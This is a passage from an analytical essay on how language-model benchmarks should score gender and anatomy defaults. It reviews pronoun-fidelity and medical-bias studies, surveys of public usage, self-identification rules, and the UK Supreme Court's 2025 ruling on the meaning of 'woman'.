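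Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, argues that a statistic can be accurate for the cases behind it and still be flawed, because it can mislead people who extend it too far. People who accept a statistic also assume something, often without noticing, about where it applies. Munton therefore distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning whether people can legitimately extend it to cases they haven't observed. The flaw can occur with any subject, including inoffensive ones.

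For example, a model that learned about prostates mainly from advice to men over 50 might have an accurate figure for the transgender share of that age group, which Gallup puts at less than 0.5%. If it applied the same figure to 20-year-olds, among whom the share is about six times as high, it would make a mistake that checking the original statistic could not reveal. Both sides can count this as an error without agreeing about what "woman" means. But Munton's criticism doesn't apply to a default that a model uses only where it is accurate, so someone who objects to that default needs Basu's argument or a similar one.

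### Alexander and Davis on categories

Every frequency so far depends on where people draw the line between men and women, and bloggers have argued about whether such a line can be mistaken. In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) imagines King Solomon calling a whale a kind of fish because he needs a ministry to manage whale oil and the ministry for fish has the ships. Whales have tiny hairs and genes like those of cattle, but Alexander argues that these facts do not show Solomon was wrong, because whether a whale is a fish depends on how people choose to group animals.

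Alexander treats "man" and "woman" in the same way. Typical men share many traits, including Y chromosomes, male genitals and a male identity, and people need a tiebreaker when the traits conflict. Many say they use chromosomes, but he expects that most would call someone with complete androgen insensitivity a woman, even though such a person has XY chromosomes and a body that doesn't respond to male hormones. He says the transgender movement proposes self-identification as the tiebreaker instead. Under that rule, a small share of men could become pregnant, which he compares to the odd enclaves on real maps. He thinks the oddity is worth accepting if it relieves severe distress and saves lives.

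Zack M. Davis replied on the forum LessWrong in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He accepts that several groupings of the same things can be legitimate but holds that each must capture a real statistical pattern. Dolphins can be grouped with fish by fins and body shape, but not by egg-laying, because 97% of known fish species lay eggs and dolphins don't. Davis argues that people's values can decide which traits they pay attention to, but not which traits go together. For example, a poisonous pill is no safer if people avoid calling it "poison" because its maker might sue.

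Davis uses mutual information to measure the harm done by a bad category. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title, job seekers can tell the pay from the title, and the mutual information is 0.918 bits. If employers then give half of the low-paid workers grand titles to please them, job seekers can no longer tell from a grand title whether the pay is good, and the mutual information falls to 0.252 bits.

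The same calculation suggests how much information "man" and "woman" lose when they follow identity instead of bodies. Take the 1,000 people with a prostate from before, and add 1,000 people without one, of whom 990 are women, 5 are men and 5 are nonbinary. If everyone used the two words strictly for bodies, the word used for a person would show whether they have a prostate, which is 1 bit of information. If everyone used people's own descriptions, the word would still provide about 0.95 bits. The loss is about 5%, compared with 73% in Davis's example, because few people's identity and body differ in this way.

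That average hides the fact that the harm falls mainly on patients such as the trans woman whom a clinic leaves off its prostate screening list. Davis could add that "woman" now helps people predict many bodily traits besides one organ. However, a word that follows identity carries information that a strictly bodily word lacks, such as how someone wants others to address them.

Alexander and Davis disagree less than they first appear to. Alexander later added a note that definitions have consequences, including confusion and openings for deceptive rhetoric, and that the facts usually leave only a few plausible definitions. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context for My Philosophy of Language Agenda*, Davis explains that the essay was an unannounced reply to Alexander. Davis accepts using "women" to include trans women where this causes no important confusion, just as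 "water" sometimes includes ice, but objects that many people won't let a speaker specify the narrower sense.

Neither position gives a reason to expect an even split after the prostate sentence. Using the rounded figures, the share for "woman" is 0.5% if the word is applied according to how people describe themselves, as Alexander proposes, and close to zero if it is applied according to their bodies.

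## Whether models set the assumption aside when told otherwise

A probability of 99% for "a man" is a model's prediction when it is told only that someone has a prostate. Users often give more information than that. For example, a patient may write that she is a woman and then ask about her prostate, and she cares whether the model goes on to call her "he".

Association scores don't measure whether a model drops its assumption about a person's gender when the text contradicts it. Suppose two models each give "he" 99% and "she" 1% when a text mentions a person's prostate and nothing else about them, so both get the same association score. The text then adds that the person is called Dana and goes by "she". One model now gives "she" 98%, while the other gives it only 30%. The audit by Hafner and colleagues could not distinguish these models, because it never states a person's gender and then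 checks whether the model's predictions match.

The baseline view is easier to defend if models drop the default when stated facts contradict it, and many of its supporters agree that they should. *Effective Communication About Pregnancy, Birth, Lactation, Breastfeeding and Newborn Care*, which argues for sexed language in maternity care, endorses using an individual's preferred terms for patients who don't identify as women. For supporters of the bias view, a default that overrides what people say about themselves is the clearest example of the harm they warn about. On the purpose-relative view, a clinic needs to know whether a model can handle a record that states both a patient's sex and gender, regardless of what the model would guess without that information.

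### Rewriting a text without changing anyone's gender

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve a person's gender when they rewrite a text. They had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short messages, averaging 66 words. Each message introduces its main character by a name, a job, a title or a family term, and then uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun at all. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every message twice, once as journalism and once as humour. The researchers counted two kinds of error, "gendering", where the model added a gendered pronoun that the original lacked, and "misgendering", where it changed a gendered word to refer to a different gender.

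When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the character in fewer than 5% of rewrites. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often supplied a gendered one that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In one message, the writer called a Mrs Thompson "they" three times. GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own narration but kept "they" inside a quotation. The writer had already settled on "they", but the model followed the title instead, though some readers will find "she" a fair guess because "Mrs" is a gendered word.

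The figure of under 5% is encouraging, but few of the messages were a hard test. Kotek and colleagues left out names, titles and family terms that clash with the pronoun, such as a mother who goes by "he", because the writers found them confusing. The only clashes they included involve jobs. Twenty messages pair a stereotypically male job with "she", and twenty pair a stereotypically female job with "he". In the other messages with a gendered pronoun, no stereotype conflicted with the pronoun.

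The scoring rules also allow a model to replace a stated pronoun with "they", so this loss of information isn't counted. Gemini did this with a male florist and a male hairdresser. The researchers saw such replacements only where the pronoun went against a stereotype or where no stereotype applied. They acknowledge that some people would experience this as misgendering. If it happened often, the true rate of lost pronouns would be higher than the published one, and the extra losses would fall on the people who fit the stereotype least.

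Some errors came from assumptions about couples. One message said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote that "her husband" came home. These and other errors outside the main design affected 2.2% of the data.

### Two kinds of test that often disagree

Earlier benchmarks used single sentences or short openings for a model to continue. MISGENDERED (2023) gives a model a named person's pronouns and tests whether it can fill a blank with the right one. TANGO (2023) gives a model a sentence that refers to someone by a pronoun and checks which pronoun the model uses when it continues the text.

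Results can depend on whether a model fills a blank or writes freely. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, adapted MISGENDERED, TANGO and a third benchmark, RUFF, so that each could be run both ways on six open models. For the probability version, they put each candidate pronoun in the blank and recorded which one made the whole text most probable. For the generation version, they let the model write and recorded the first pronoun it produced. The two versions gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the test items, and on 24.2% of those about people who use the newer pronoun "xe".

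Agreement on about 80% of items sounds high, but two unrelated tests can reach it. If each test marks 90% of answers correct at random, they will agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of items. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation that allows for such chance agreement, on which 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. On MISGENDERED it was close to 0 for nearly every model and pronoun. On TANGO it ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The blanks for TANGO came from text that the models had written themselves, whereas the fixed sentences in MISGENDERED are ones that a model would be unlikely to produce. The audit's sentences about prostates and uteruses are fixed in the same way, so its probabilities may be a poor guide to what a chatbot writes about a patient.

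The researchers also read 2,400 of the generated texts. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job, and Llama-3.1-70B did this especially for people who use "xe". An automatic check for wrong pronouns passes such texts, even though they don't show that the model can use the right one. The check also missed wrong pronouns that came later in a text and sometimes counted pronouns that referred to somebody else.

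Some models, when told that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he/him/his", wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl", which bears directly on the dispute about "woman". A supporter of the bias view will call this misgendering. Someone who follows Byrne could answer that a girl may go by "he", so the two statements don't conflict. But both should object to the sentence, because the models' only evidence for it was a first name. Subramonian and colleagues say that whether such words misgender a real person depends on the context.

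### Why a stated fact can lose to a default

A model that has read someone's pronoun may still produce the wrong one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of models to find out why. A typical item mentions a technician who goes by "they", then a customer who goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The correct answer is "they", but a model that relies on the stereotype of technicians will choose "he", and one that repeats the most recent pronoun will choose "she".

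The researchers copied parts of a model's internal state from one text into another to see how its answer changed. They found all three influences (the stated pronoun, the stereotype and the most recent pronoun) in every model they searched this way. They also fitted a formula that combines the three to predict the answers of ten models. The similarity between its predictions and the models' real pronoun probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. For Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity was 0.915 without the stated pronoun in the formula, but 0.700 without the stereotype and the most recent pronoun. Most of the other models showed the same pattern less strongly.

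A model therefore keeps its default even when the text states a contrary fact, and the default can still override that fact. Trinley and colleagues studied jobs, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with organs. The link between "prostate" and "he" is presumably stronger in training text than the link between "technician" and "he", which would make it harder to override. But a sentence about a woman's prostate is also unusual enough that a model might give it more weight.

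Models can also choose the wrong pronoun because they confuse two people, rather than because of a belief about gender. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) ran similar tests in German, where the noun itself usually indicates gender. "Tierärztin", for example, means a female vet. When the text mentioned no one else, seven models matched "er" (he) and "sie" (she) to such nouns almost perfectly. Accuracy fell sharply when the text also mentioned a second person with a different pronoun. Most of the errors repeated the second person's pronoun. For one German model, about 86% of errors did so when the text had one sentence about that person. Human readers got all 600 of the items they checked right.

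Mewes and colleagues also found that models could reproduce the German neopronouns "xier" and "en" once a text had used them, but almost never produced them otherwise. The same may be true of "genderqueer", which some models in the 2025 audit gave a very low probability.

Training in step-by-step reasoning can help models follow stated pronouns. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions that developers had trained on worked solutions, mainly in mathematics, code and logic. Across six pronoun benchmarks, accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms, so a model with 50% accuracy would reach about 65%. Part of the gain came from the models following instructions better, and on the harder benchmarks the improved models were still only slightly better than chance. Llama-3.3-70B, the only model that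 developers had already tuned to follow instructions, got worse on MISGENDERED. These models were no longer new in 2026, and the strongest current systems may make far fewer such mistakes.

### How far models differ

Newer models don't share a single default. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* covers ten models from nine companies, released between April 2025 and June 2026. Each model had to imagine who wrote each of 40 childlike phrases, such as one about a doll called Molly or a Superman action figure, with ten attempts per phrase. A score of 0 means the model always gave the stereotypical answer, 1 means it always gave the opposite one, and a nonbinary writer counts as 0.5.

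| Model | Score on feminine phrases | Score on masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Qwen3.6 attributed every masculine phrase to a boy every time, but also attributed some of the feminine ones to a boy. Mistral Small 4 tended to do the opposite. Three of the ten models showed the first pattern, two showed the second (though the result for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disappeared when the researchers left out the control phrases), and five showed no significant difference. A finding about how one company's model treats gender may therefore be wrong, or even backwards, for another's.

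These scores describe how models guess the writer's gender from hints. Six control phrases state the gender, as in "I am a clever girl", but none combines it with a contrary hint. Testing phrases such as "I am a girl and I love my Superman figure" would show whether models that guess differently also differ in how readily they drop a guess when told the writer's gender.

### Two errors in medicine

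A wrong assumption about a patient's body can do more harm than a wrong pronoun in a medical letter. *Beyond the Binary* retells a case from a 2019 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Sam, a 32-year-old trans man, came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. He told staff that he was transgender, but the electronic record listed him as male, and they assessed him as a man whose condition was not urgent. Several hours later he delivered a stillborn baby.

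No language model was involved, but the staff inferred from "man" that Sam had a male body, although Sam had given them the information that should have stopped them. On the bias view, they were wrong to apply the folk mapping. The case is also an example of the loss of information about sex that concerns Sullivan, because an entry for gender had replaced one for sex.

Language models have made the same mistake. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) gave 38 questions and invented clinical notes to the May 2024 versions of four models. In one question, a trans man considering hormone therapy asked whether testosterone would make him infertile. Gemini 1.5 Flash warned that the treatment suppresses sperm production and suggested freezing sperm beforehand. This is advice for someone with testes, although the question said that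 the man was trans.

Models gave inappropriate answers at similar rates whether or not a prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. Medically trained reviewers judged 43–62% of answers inappropriate, depending on the model, when the prompt mentioned one, and 47–65% when it didn't. Many failures were ordinary inaccuracies, such as outdated advice on cervical screening. Chang and colleagues thought the bias was more severe in answers that involved an LGBTQIA+ identity, but with only 21 prompts of one kind and 17 of the other, the overall rates are weak evidence either way.

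Their set also includes an intersex patient, a woman with androgen insensitivity syndrome who needs reassurance that she can take common painkillers for her knee. Her condition is irrelevant to the answer, so the case tests only whether it distracts the model. A harder case would be a question about whether she needs cervical screening. Women with the complete form of the syndrome usually have no uterus or cervix, so a model that infers a cervix from "woman" would invite her to screening she doesn't need.

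Models can also get such questions right. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reproduces an answer about screening for a trans man. The answer recommends cervical checks "if cervix present" and breast checks if breast tissue is present, and describes screening as "anatomy-based, not identity-based". A reader could accept the whole answer without deciding whether the patient is a man.

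Researchers have less direct evidence about the opposite error, ignoring a patient's sex when it matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes one way to look for it. Models diagnosed published cases and then judged whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis and, in a separate prompt, whether it was necessary. The answers can differ because a patient's sex may make a disease more likely without being needed to identify it. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a relatively high failure rate on questions about women's health, but those failures could come from a lack of medical knowledge rather than from overlooking sex.

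### Sex where it should make no difference

For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short patient histories across 44 medical specialties, in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. When they removed all mention of sex and made four models choose "male" or "female", every model chose one sex more often than the other.

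| Model | Chose "female" when forced to choose | Declined to choose when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

The effects are larger in some specialties than the overall figures suggest. All four models labelled every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male. The results also depend heavily on the question. GPT-4o mini leaned most strongly towards "female", but this lean disappeared when the model could decline to answer (right-hand column). A test that forced a choice would have found a large bias in a model that made no assumption when it could decline.

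In the last experiment, the models listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each patient. Depending on the model, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis for 58–78% of the pairs. Most of the differences were small. The average overlap (the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists) was between 0.66 and 0.78. For comparison, two lists that share four of their five diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67.

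Some of that difference is probably chance, because the models' answers varied from run to run. When the researchers increased the randomness, GPT-4o mini's overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.50. They summarised ten runs for each version, which reduces the problem, but they only published comparisons between male and female lists. Comparing two sets of ten runs for the same patient and sex would show how much the lists differ by chance.

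Tsintsiper and colleagues define sex as a binary label assigned at birth and exclude intersex variation and later changes to a patient's sex marker. Their results therefore show that models sometimes use sex when they shouldn't, but not what models do when a patient's sex and gender identity differ.

Word lists can remove the same patients from a benchmark. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of how models prioritise patients, filters its material with a list of "gender-relevant" terms that includes "uterus", "prostate" and "testosterone", as well as "thyroid". Using such a list to exclude cases where changing the patient's gender would affect the medical judgment also excludes cases where a gender word and an organ don't match.

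### Ten patients in a thousand

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and 10 of them have anatomy that the folk mapping doesn't predict from their recorded gender. A model that always follows the mapping is wrong about all 10 but still has an accuracy of 99%.

Another model searches each record for information about organs. It is right about 9 of the 10, but it misreads the records of 20 of the other 990 patients. Its accuracy is

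(970 + 9) / 1,000 = 97.9%

A benchmark that reports overall accuracy will rank the first model higher. If the benchmark instead averages the accuracy for the two groups of patients, the first model scores 50% and the second about 94%.

Neither figure is enough to decide which model the clinic should use. The second model avoids 9 errors among the 10 patients but makes 20 more among the rest, so it does less harm only if an error about one of the 10 is more than 2.2 times as serious as an error about one of the others. That could easily be true, because a man who has never had a cervix will probably query an invitation to cervical screening, whereas a trans man who gets no invitation may not notice. But the clinic has to make that judgement itself, and it needs the two accuracy figures separately to do so.

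Random sampling makes the problem worse. If a designer tests the models on 100 patients drawn at random from such a population, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is unusual in this way. To learn how a model treats these patients, designers must deliberately write cases about them.

The records also need checking. *Emergency department presentations by trans and gender diverse people in Sydney, Australia* covers 340 patients over five years. The registered gender matched the patient's current identity in only 47.1% of cases, and staff used the wrong gender or a former name in 22.6% of discharge letters. A model that followed such records would repeat their errors. Recording only sex at birth doesn't solve the problem either. *Oncological needs in transgender patients* reports that Italian screening programmes often invite people on that basis and miss transgender people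 who have legally changed their gender.

### Crossing identity with anatomy

The appointment experiment by Hirsch and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models set the default assumption aside when given the facts, because each profile stated both the patient's sex at birth and gender identity. When asked for an explanation, several models, including GPT-4o, moved towards an equal split in gynaecology and prostate care, but Grok 3 kept a clear preference for cisgender patients. However, the profiles didn't list the patients' organs.

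A fuller test would state both identity and anatomy and vary them independently. A designer could write 12 short records for a patient called Dana, combining four versions of identity (a woman who goes by "she", a man who goes by "he", a nonbinary person who goes by "they", or no information) with three of anatomy (a prostate, a uterus, or no information). The model would then answer the same questions about each record. The table shows which answers supporters of each view would accept when Dana identifies as a woman, goes by "she" and has a prostate.

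| Question | Baseline view | Bias view | Purpose-relative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a doctor discuss prostate screening with Dana? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which pronoun belongs in a referral letter? | "She", out of courtesy, though some would insist on "he" | "She" | "She", if the letter should refer to Dana as she wishes |
| How should "Dana is a ..." end? | "Man" on Byrne's definition, "woman" if the default allows exceptions | "Woman" | It depends on the concept of gender the test has declared |

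Most of the disagreement is over the question in the last row. A designer could leave it out and still learn whether a model uses what it has been told.

Supporters of the three views would also expect different results. Those who regard the default as knowledge about the population should expect models to stop relying on it once a record supplies the facts, and so to make no more mistakes about Dana when she has a prostate than when she has a uterus. Supporters of the bias view should expect more mistakes on records that contradict the folk mapping, and expect the wrong answers to match the mapping. On the purpose-relative view, a model might handle pronouns well and organs badly, or the reverse, and a single score would then mislead anyone choosing a model for one of those tasks.

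Errors on records where identity and anatomy clash need to be compared with errors on records where they agree. Suppose a model uses the wrong pronoun in 12% of the first kind and 4% of the second. The 4% reflects general confusion, the kind Mewes and colleagues found when a text mentions two people. Only the remaining 8 percentage points are evidence that the default has overridden a stated fact. A model with a 12% error rate on both would be just as unreliable for Dana, but its developers would need to fix how it keeps track of people rather than what it associates with prostates.

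Some of the records should describe people whose gender nobody in this debate disputes, such as a woman who has had a hysterectomy. If a model offers her cervical screening based only on the word "woman", ignoring the operation in her notes, supporters of all three views can count that as an error. For some questions, the answer key also needs more than whether the patient has a particular organ. The American College of Radiology's advice on breast screening, as summarised in *Androgen receptor-positive, locoregionally advanced breast cancer in a transgender man*, applies to people at average risk from the age of 40. It covers women who are not transgender, trans women who have used hormones for at least five years, and trans men who haven't had both breasts removed. A model given only the fact that Dana is a trans woman can't determine whether the advice covers her. It should ask how long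 she has taken hormones, but a test that accepts only "yes" or "no" would mark that question as a failure.

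## Who decides which mapping a benchmark counts as correct

Doctors can write most of the answer key for questions about Dana's screening. But they have no special authority over how the sentence "Dana is a ..." should end, and no other group has an authority that all sides accept. Schiappa, a scholar of rhetoric who wrote a book about such disputes, asks who should have the power to define sex and gender, and thinks choosing a definition is partly an ethical act. Benchmark designers usually rely on an outside authority, which can be the public, the people a test describes, the law, or the governments and companies that buy and build the models.

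### Polls of the public

Most Americans agree with the folk mapping when a pollster asks about it in general terms. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey in which 10,357 adults chose between two statements. Sixty-seven per cent said sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, and 31% said someone can be a man or a woman even if that differs from their sex at birth. AP-NORC's *Most say gender is determined at birth* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 68%, from a May 2025 poll of 1,175 adults. About half of Democrats in that poll thought identity can differ from sex at birth, compared with 22% of independents and 11% of Republicans. According to Gallup's *Two-Thirds in U.S. Prefer Birth Sex on IDs, in Athletics*, 66% want passports and driving licences to show birth sex rather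 than gender identity.

These polls support one premise of the neutrality argument, that the folk mapping is the mainstream view, at least in the United States. They are less informative about the prostate sentence, because Pew asked about people whose gender differs from their sex at birth, and nothing in the sentence indicates such a difference. Someone among the 31% could guess "a man" because most people with a prostate are men. So the share of the public that would accept "a man" as a default is probably higher than 67%, but the share that would rule out "a woman" could be lower.

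People's opinions about what "man" and "woman" mean also don't determine their opinions about how to treat trans people. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, in February 2025, found that 56% of adults favoured policies to protect trans people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public spaces, and 16% opposed them. Unless opinion changed a great deal by November, many people who think sex at birth decides who is a woman also favour those protections. Of those who said gender can differ from birth sex, 37% were uncomfortable with trans athletes playing on teams that don't match their birth sex. A benchmark designer therefore can't infer from a poll about definitions how the public wants a model to behave.

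Suppose a benchmark asks whether Dana, a trans woman, is a man or a woman, and the public divides as it did in Pew's survey. Among those who answer, about 68% would say "man" and 32% "woman". If the answer key accepts only the majority answer, a model that always says "man" gets a perfect score, while a model that says "woman" 32% of the time, as the public does, is marked wrong 32% of the time. Half of Democrats would also count as biased under this key.

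A designer could avoid that result by using the public's shares as the baseline and adding up the absolute differences, as Bommasani and Liang do. The model that copies the public then scores 0, which is perfect, and the model that always says "man" scores

|1 − 0.68| + |0 − 0.32| = 0.64

But 32% is the share of people who hold an opinion, not the chance that Dana is a woman. A model that matched this figure would call Dana a woman in about a third of its letters and a man in the rest, which would satisfy neither side of the dispute.

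### How people use "man" and "woman"

People don't always speak according to the principles they state in polls. In *"Men" and "Women" in Everyday English*, Jarvis (2022) tested usage with an invented country, Dianesia, whose adults each belong to one of two groups. The breadwinners are competitive, wear trousers, have high status, and have vaginas, ovaries and XX chromosomes. The childcarers are compassionate, wear skirts, have low status, and have penises, testicles and XY chromosomes. Four hundred native English speakers each answered one question, such as "In Dianesia, are the women the breadwinners?"

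Of the 400 respondents, 290 (72.5%) applied "men" and "women" according to sex, 22 (5.5%) applied them according to social role, and 88 (22%) answered "Can't say". Among those who gave a definite answer, 93% applied the words according to sex. Changing the order of the answers, the order of the description or the wording of the question made no significant difference.

Jarvis invited the undecided participants back and described a version of Dianesia in which the people with penises were the breadwinners. Of the 60 who took part, 31 now gave the usual answer, which suggests that for them the words require both a body and a role. The other 29 still couldn't say, and nine of them wanted to know the Dianesians' gender identities. In a smaller survey of people aged 18 to 20, 62% went by sex and 11% by role.

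Dianesia resembles the prostate sentence because it describes people's bodies but not their identities. The results are good evidence that most English speakers would complete the sentence with "a man". They can't show how the same people would describe someone who has a prostate and says she is a woman, because no Dianesian says whether they are a man or a woman. Jarvis acknowledges that other wordings might bring out a distinction based on gender identity. Participants could also answer "Can't say", and more than a fifth did. A log-probability ratio has no equivalent option, so a benchmark that used the survey as its baseline would have to discard those answers.

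Other experiments also suggest that breaking with a social role seldom changes how people apply the words "man" and "woman". In a study by Guo, Dweck and Markman, participants read about people who violated traditional gender norms and still counted them as truly men or women. On some measures that relied on verbal cues, though, the words did seem to carry an ideal that a person could fail to meet.

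Salari Rad, Shackleford and colleagues (2019), in *Folk theories of gender and anti-transgender attitudes*, supplied the missing information about identity. They told 1,323 American adults about Jack, whose parents raised him as a boy and who came to identify as a woman called Jill, or about a Jill who became Jack. In every story the character changed name, hair and clothes, and in half the character also had hormone therapy and surgery. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the character was male, female, a man and a woman. The researchers combined the ratings into an index from 0, where the character's gender is entirely the one assigned at birth, to 100, where it is entirely the one the character identifies with.

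The index averaged 53 in the first study and 54 in the second. In the first study, 18.2% of participants scored 0 and 19.9% scored 100, so most fell between the positions a pollster would offer. Hormones and surgery raised the index by about 13 points in each study. Women scored higher than men, by 17 points in the first study and 9 in the second. People gave slightly more weight to identity when the question used "man" and "woman" than when it used "male" and "female".

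The participants were not a representative sample, and many were liberal or had no religion, so their average is weak evidence about the whole country. Still, the pattern fits neither side's view. People who think hormones and surgery can change someone's gender don't hold the strict folk mapping. But they still tie gender to the body, whereas Hafner and colleagues want models to treat the two as independent. The prostate is a harder case, because surgeons usually leave it in place when they operate on a trans woman's genitals. Someone who thinks this surgery makes Jill a woman therefore has to accept that some women have prostates.

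Philosophers who defend the majority's definition would not treat even a clear majority as settling the matter. Byrne writes that the evidence for his thesis shouldn't come from the ordinary use of "woman", because people can misapply a word when they have a mistaken idea of what it refers to. On his view, if a survey showed that 90% of speakers call trans women "women", all of those speakers could still be wrong. A designer who chooses a baseline by majority opinion has to be ready to change it when opinion changes, and someone who agrees with Byrne has no reason to accept that.

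The answer key also depends on how designers collect opinions. The crowd workers who judged the 2016 word embedding had just read an example that paired "penis" with "man". In *Gender is a multifaceted concept* (2020), people listed whatever came to mind when they thought about gender. Those who fitted the usual gender norms mostly gave pairs such as "male" and "female", while others gave more answers about social context, such as "queer". A panel recruited mainly from one group would produce a different key from a panel recruited mainly from the other.

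### The people a test describes

Many researchers give priority to the people being described. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, argues that self-identification should be the "gold standard" for recording the gender of people in a study. Self-identification respects people's autonomy, and people can usually report their own gender reliably. Larson asks researchers to state which theory of gender they use, but he doesn't endorse one for every study. He also asks them to avoid gender as a variable unless they need it, to explain how they assigned each label, and to recognise that some people find the question difficult.

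One of Larson's examples shows what can go wrong without this rule. A team building a program to guess the gender of Twitter users needed users whose gender it already knew, and found them through accounts connected with sororities, fraternities, and male and female hygiene products. The program then learned to predict labels that the researchers had inferred from users' behaviour. Larson borrows the phrase "house of mirrors" for such designs, which can only confirm the assumption that went into them. A benchmark is circular in the same way if it labels people by their organs and then rewards a model for linking organs with gender.

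*Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of research on search engines and recommendation systems, found that self-identification was already the norm there. The review calls it the most ethical way to collect data on gender, but warns that it can still misgender people if the form offers only two boxes. To avoid this problem, Larson used an open text box in his own study. Participants wrote eight different labels, such as "Fem", "F" and "Cis Male", which he sorted into "Gender F" and "Gender M", and he admits that this still produced the binary of the folk view.

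The rule works well for Larson's purpose of labelling people who can answer a question. It doesn't settle the prostate sentence, because the person in it doesn't exist and has stated no identity. In the 12 records for Dana, self-identification would supply the correct pronoun in the nine that state an identity, but not in the other three. A designer could fill the gap with survey figures on how people with prostates describe themselves, but that would turn a rule about respecting individuals into a prediction about strangers. Accepting "they", or a question about how Dana wants the clinic to address her, would be more faithful to the rule.

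Self-identification also doesn't establish what people mean by a gender label. Larson points out that a 76-year-old American woman and a 20-year-old who recently moved from Turkey to Germany may both call themselves female and mean different things by it. Someone who agrees with Byrne could accept Larson's rule as the best way to record gender identity and still deny that the answers show who is a woman.

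A community can also help decide what a test should measure. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person or group, and the other applies it to straight or cisgender people. In one pair, the stereotype is that nobody likes transgender people because they are "faking their identity", and the second sentence replaces "transgender" with "cisgender".

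The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability for the LGBTQ+ group. Felkner and colleagues compare only the words that both sentences share, so the rarity of the word "transgender" doesn't itself lower the probability, whereas it does in the Folk–Subversive ratio of the 2025 audit. The average across 20 models, most of them now old, was 66.5. Felkner and colleagues treat 50 as the ideal because the two versions are then equally likely on the whole.

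The respondents supplied the stereotypes, but the researchers took the ideal score of 50 from an earlier benchmark. This became a problem when they retrained 16 of the models on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. The average score fell from 66.5 to 49.5, and the largest GPT-2 model's score fell to 36.7, meaning it now linked the stereotypes more with straight and cisgender people than with LGBTQ+ people. Felkner and colleagues write that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means, and that researchers, users and the LGBTQ+ community will have to work it out together.

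The survey is a reason to think this benchmark measures real harm better than one whose designers guess what hurts people. But respondents weren't asked about the prostate sentence, so the community's answer to it is unknown. If a designer did ask, respondents might disagree, since trans women themselves disagree about what makes someone a woman. The answers would also depend on who was surveyed. About 20% of the WinoQueer respondents described themselves as transgender and 25% as nonbinary. Most respondents were American, and older people were underrepresented.

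### What a court decides

A legal definition looks like a more stable authority, because a court must reach an answer and give reasons for it. The best-known recent example is the UK Supreme Court's *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025). The case began with a 2018 Scottish law that set a target for women to make up half the non-executive members of public boards. Government guidance counted a trans woman towards the target if she had a gender recognition certificate. This certificate changes a person's gender in law, and UK adults can obtain one by showing that they have or have had gender dysphoria and have lived in their new gender for two years. For Women Scotland, a feminist organisation, argued that the guidance was unlawful.

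The guidance relied on the Equality Act 2010, which defines a woman as "a female of any age". The court had to decide whether "female" there meant sex at birth or the sex on a certificate. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, a certificate changes a person's gender "for all purposes", subject to exceptions in other legislation. Two Scottish courts accepted the government's reading, and the judge in the first, Lady Haldane, wrote that the language of the 2004 Act "could scarcely be clearer". On 16 April 2025 the five Supreme Court judges unanimously disagreed, holding that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, by which they mean sex at birth.

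The Equality Act protects women from pregnancy discrimination, which was important to the judges' reasoning. If the certificate determined who counted as a woman, a trans man who had one would be a man under the Act, and those protections would not apply to him when he became pregnant. Devinney and colleagues use men who give birth to argue that gender words should not depend on bodies, but the judges used the same fact to conclude that in this Act they must.

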